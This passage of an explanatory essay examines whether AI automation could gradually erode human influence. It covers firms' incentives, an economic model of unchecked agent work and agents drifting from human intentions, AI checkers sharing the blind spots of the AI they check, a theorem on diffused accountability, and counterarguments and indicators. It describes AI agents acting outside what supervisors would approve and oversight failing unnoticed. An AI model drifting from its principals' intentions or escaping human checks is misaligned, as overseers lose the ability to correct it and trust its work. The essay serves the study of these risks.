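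In the worst case, people can no longer secure basic necessities. In a milder one, they grow richer but matter less to the economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while household spending grows from 70 to 140. The average household is twice as well off and sees no reason to worry in its own finances, but households' share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. A statistician with the national accounts would see that decline immediately.

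### Would people fail to notice, or fail to stop it?

Some steps in this argument concern what participants know, and others concern what it pays them to do.

| Step | Mainly about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms automate because it pays | Incentives | Firms that keep people in charge do equally well |
| Profits, output and ratings keep rising | Knowledge | These figures fall soon after people start to lose out |
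| The figures stop reflecting what people want | Knowledge | Independent checks reveal the difference cheaply |
| Institutions need people less and respond to them less | Incentives | Governments that don't need taxpayers still serve them well |
| Anyone who holds back loses ground | Incentives | Firms or countries agree on limits and keep to them |
| No single decision looks like the cause | Knowledge | Investigators can trace the result to particular choices |

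The difference matters because information can correct ignorance but often can't change incentives. Suppose ten garlic-press makers each employ a trainee, and each could save £10,000 a year by using software instead. Trainees become experts whom any of the ten firms may later hire, so each lost trainee eventually costs every firm £2,000 a year. A firm that replaces its trainee gains £8,000 a year, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each saves £10,000 a year but loses £20,000.

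If the firms don't know about the £2,000, they could learn about it from a good study. But a firm that has read the study still gains £8,000 by replacing its trainee. To keep the trainees, the firms would need a binding agreement, or the government would need to charge more than £8,000 for each one replaced.

In one version of Critch's story, extra information also doesn't change the ending. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the automated companies spend and why. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries either relax their rules or decline in importance.

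Christiano expects many people to have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong", while experts disagree because people really are getting richer. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The public would then know roughly which way the economy was heading but not which company or law to change, and Christiano expects its demands for reform to be poorly aimed.

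### What happens when nobody can afford to check the work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn part of this argument into an economic model. They compare the cost of having AI do a task, $c_A$, with the cost of having a person check the result, $c_H$. Tasks run from 0 to 1, where a higher $i$ means a task that is harder to automate:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K_C}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t(i)}{S}$$

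Firms automate a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and check the work if checking costs less than a fixed budget. More computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't make checking cheaper. The cost of checking depends on how long a mistake takes to show and how experienced the checkers are. A bad price for a garlic press is easy to catch because it shows up in sales within days, but a weak hinge may take years to break.

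Firms may leave work unchecked because they lack the incentive to check it or because nobody can. A firm lacks the incentive when a check would cost more than it expects to lose from a failure, partly because others would bear some of the damage. In other cases, nobody could find out whether the work was sound, however much they spent, because the results take too long to appear or are too complex.

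The model calculates the amount of harmful unchecked work as

$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of work AI agents do, $s_v$ is the share that people can afford to check, and $\tau$ measures how closely the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks, people can check 600 of them, and $\tau$ is 0.9. Then $X_A$ is 40. If the agents do 3,000 tasks and people can still check only 600, $X_A$ is 240. A manager who counts completed tasks sees output triple, while the harmful part grows sixfold.

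Catalini and colleagues also expect $\tau$ to fall as agents take on more work that people can't check. With a constant amount of oversight, it settles at

$$\tau^{*} = \frac{T}{T + \eta\,\Delta}$$

where $T$ is the share of human time spent on oversight, $\Delta$ is the share of tasks agents can do minus the share people can check (when this is positive), and $\eta$ measures how quickly agents drift. If $\eta$ is 1 and people spend 10% of their time on oversight, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers $\tau^{*}$ from 0.5 to 0.2. To bring it back to 0.5, people would have to spend 40% of their time on oversight.

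Meanwhile, people may be getting worse at checking, because they gain experience partly by doing routine work. In the model, if routine work falls from 50% of people's time to 10% and no other training replaces it, their experience eventually falls by four fifths and checking costs five times as much. The recent drop in hiring of young people for AI-exposed occupations would fit this account, though AI may not be its main cause.

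Firms could use AI to check AI, but the checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Suppose an agent gets 5% of tasks wrong. If an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors, 0.5% of tasks end up wrong. If a checker based on the same model misses four fifths of them, 4% do. In both cases, the firm's records would show that every task was checked. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that such failures can look exactly like real agreement, because every agent reaches the same conclusion and none reports a problem.

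These results depend on strong assumptions. The model counts unchecked agent work as adding nothing useful, although much of it may be good. The curves Catalini and colleagues plot are illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how fast real agents drift. The core model also takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. In a real market, if unchecked presses kept breaking, buyers might pay extra for tested ones, and makers would then spend more on testing. Catalini and colleagues accept that budgets can change, and recommend raising them through liability rules and insurance that make firms pay for the harm they cause.

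### Who would be responsible?

Liability rules need somebody to hold liable. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove a theorem about when this becomes difficult. It applies to groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For example, a manager may set targets for an agent whose reports then shape the manager's next targets. The theorem considers ways of dividing responsibility that meet four conditions:

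- Only members who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- No member bears more responsibility than its ability to predict the outcome allows.
- At least one member bears a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

The theorem defines an agent's autonomy as how much it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. If every agent's autonomy is above $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of members in the smallest loop, no division of responsibility meets all four conditions.

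A simplified example shows where this threshold comes from. Suppose a loop has three members, and high autonomy limits each to at most 30% of the responsibility for what happens. Together they can bear only 90%, so nobody bears the remaining 10%. At the threshold of two thirds, each could bear a third, which is just enough to cover the whole.

More audits or transparency can't solve this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, but a simulation can't show how many real companies are above the threshold.

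The theorem also doesn't show that such a group will do harm, or that nobody would notice if it did. And the law doesn't always require the four conditions. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it could not have predicted, and under joint and several liability a court can make any one of several defendants pay for all the harm they caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga see this doctrine as a precedent for the shared accountability they think autonomous agents will require.

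### Why might the drift not happen?

People can react to a loss without understanding the whole economy. Customers stop buying presses that break, shareholders replace a board that pays them nothing, and voters remove governments that ignore them. If each company's AI faithfully serves the owners, the company's profits should also pay for things they want, and the AI should warn them if it foresees trouble.

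Company owners may tell their AI to stop consulting them, because a company that waits for its board loses deals to one that doesn't. Losses can also be hard to see. A household whose income has doubled may not realize that its income could have tripled. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest becomes weaker too, since a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

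In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like theirs include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička adds that countries regulate AI differently, so they are unlikely to all follow the same path, and that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

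These examples are good evidence that people would notice a drift, but weaker evidence that they could stop it. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt AI. People can also misjudge what is happening. Jedlička points out that when companies cut jobs, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI caused the cuts. A movement could therefore form against a drift that isn't happening, or blame the wrong companies for a real one.

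Prices and law correct many errors too. A maker that can prove its presses last longer can charge more for them, and an insurer can charge careless firms higher premiums. Germany's competition authority acted against Amazon's price caps even though sellers could not see how the caps worked. But the law can be slow. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

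Prices have a more basic limitation, because they respond to whoever has money to spend. In the economy where households' share of spending falls to 14%, prices could work perfectly and still direct most production towards something other than what households want.

The history of automation may be the best reason to doubt such a drift. Workers' pay stayed at roughly the same share of American GDP through electrification and the spread of computers, although both replaced a great deal of human work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do those as well. If AI remains poor at some essential work, or too expensive to use for it, people will keep much of the influence they have because their work is needed.

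Nobody has yet measured a case of the whole process. Catalini and colleagues cite smaller precursors, including the Flash Crash and the 2021 failure of Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to price homes and overpaid for them. But share prices recovered within the hour in the Flash Crash, and Zillow's losses soon became obvious, so both are also examples of people noticing errors. The software company that asked its programmers to double their output is another weak example, because people checked a smaller share of the code but did not have to undo a larger share.

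Supporters can correctly answer that hidden harm would leave few examples, but we would also expect few examples if there were no hidden harm.

### What could show whether people are losing influence?

Better indicators could help to settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues propose several, and each could mislead in its own way.

| Proposed indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Statisticians would have to decide how much of a firm's income AI earned |
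| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Managers may approve AI's decisions without considering them |
| Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | A system may spend a lot on exactly what its owner wants |
| Share of popular content that people mainly create | People may write to suit a recommendation algorithm |
| Complexity of new laws | Laws can become complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

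Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. Suppose a manager approves 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. The company's records show that a person made every decision, but the manager had an average of only 72 seconds for each. The company could learn more by slipping in 20 deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the manager rejects. If the manager approves 18 of them, the manager's approval is very little evidence that a recommendation is good.

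Testing a whole country is harder, because researchers can't pass bad laws as an experiment. They could instead study whether government decisions still change when public opinion does, though both may be responding to the same news. The main obstacle to testing companies is getting access to the relevant records, most of which the companies hold themselves.
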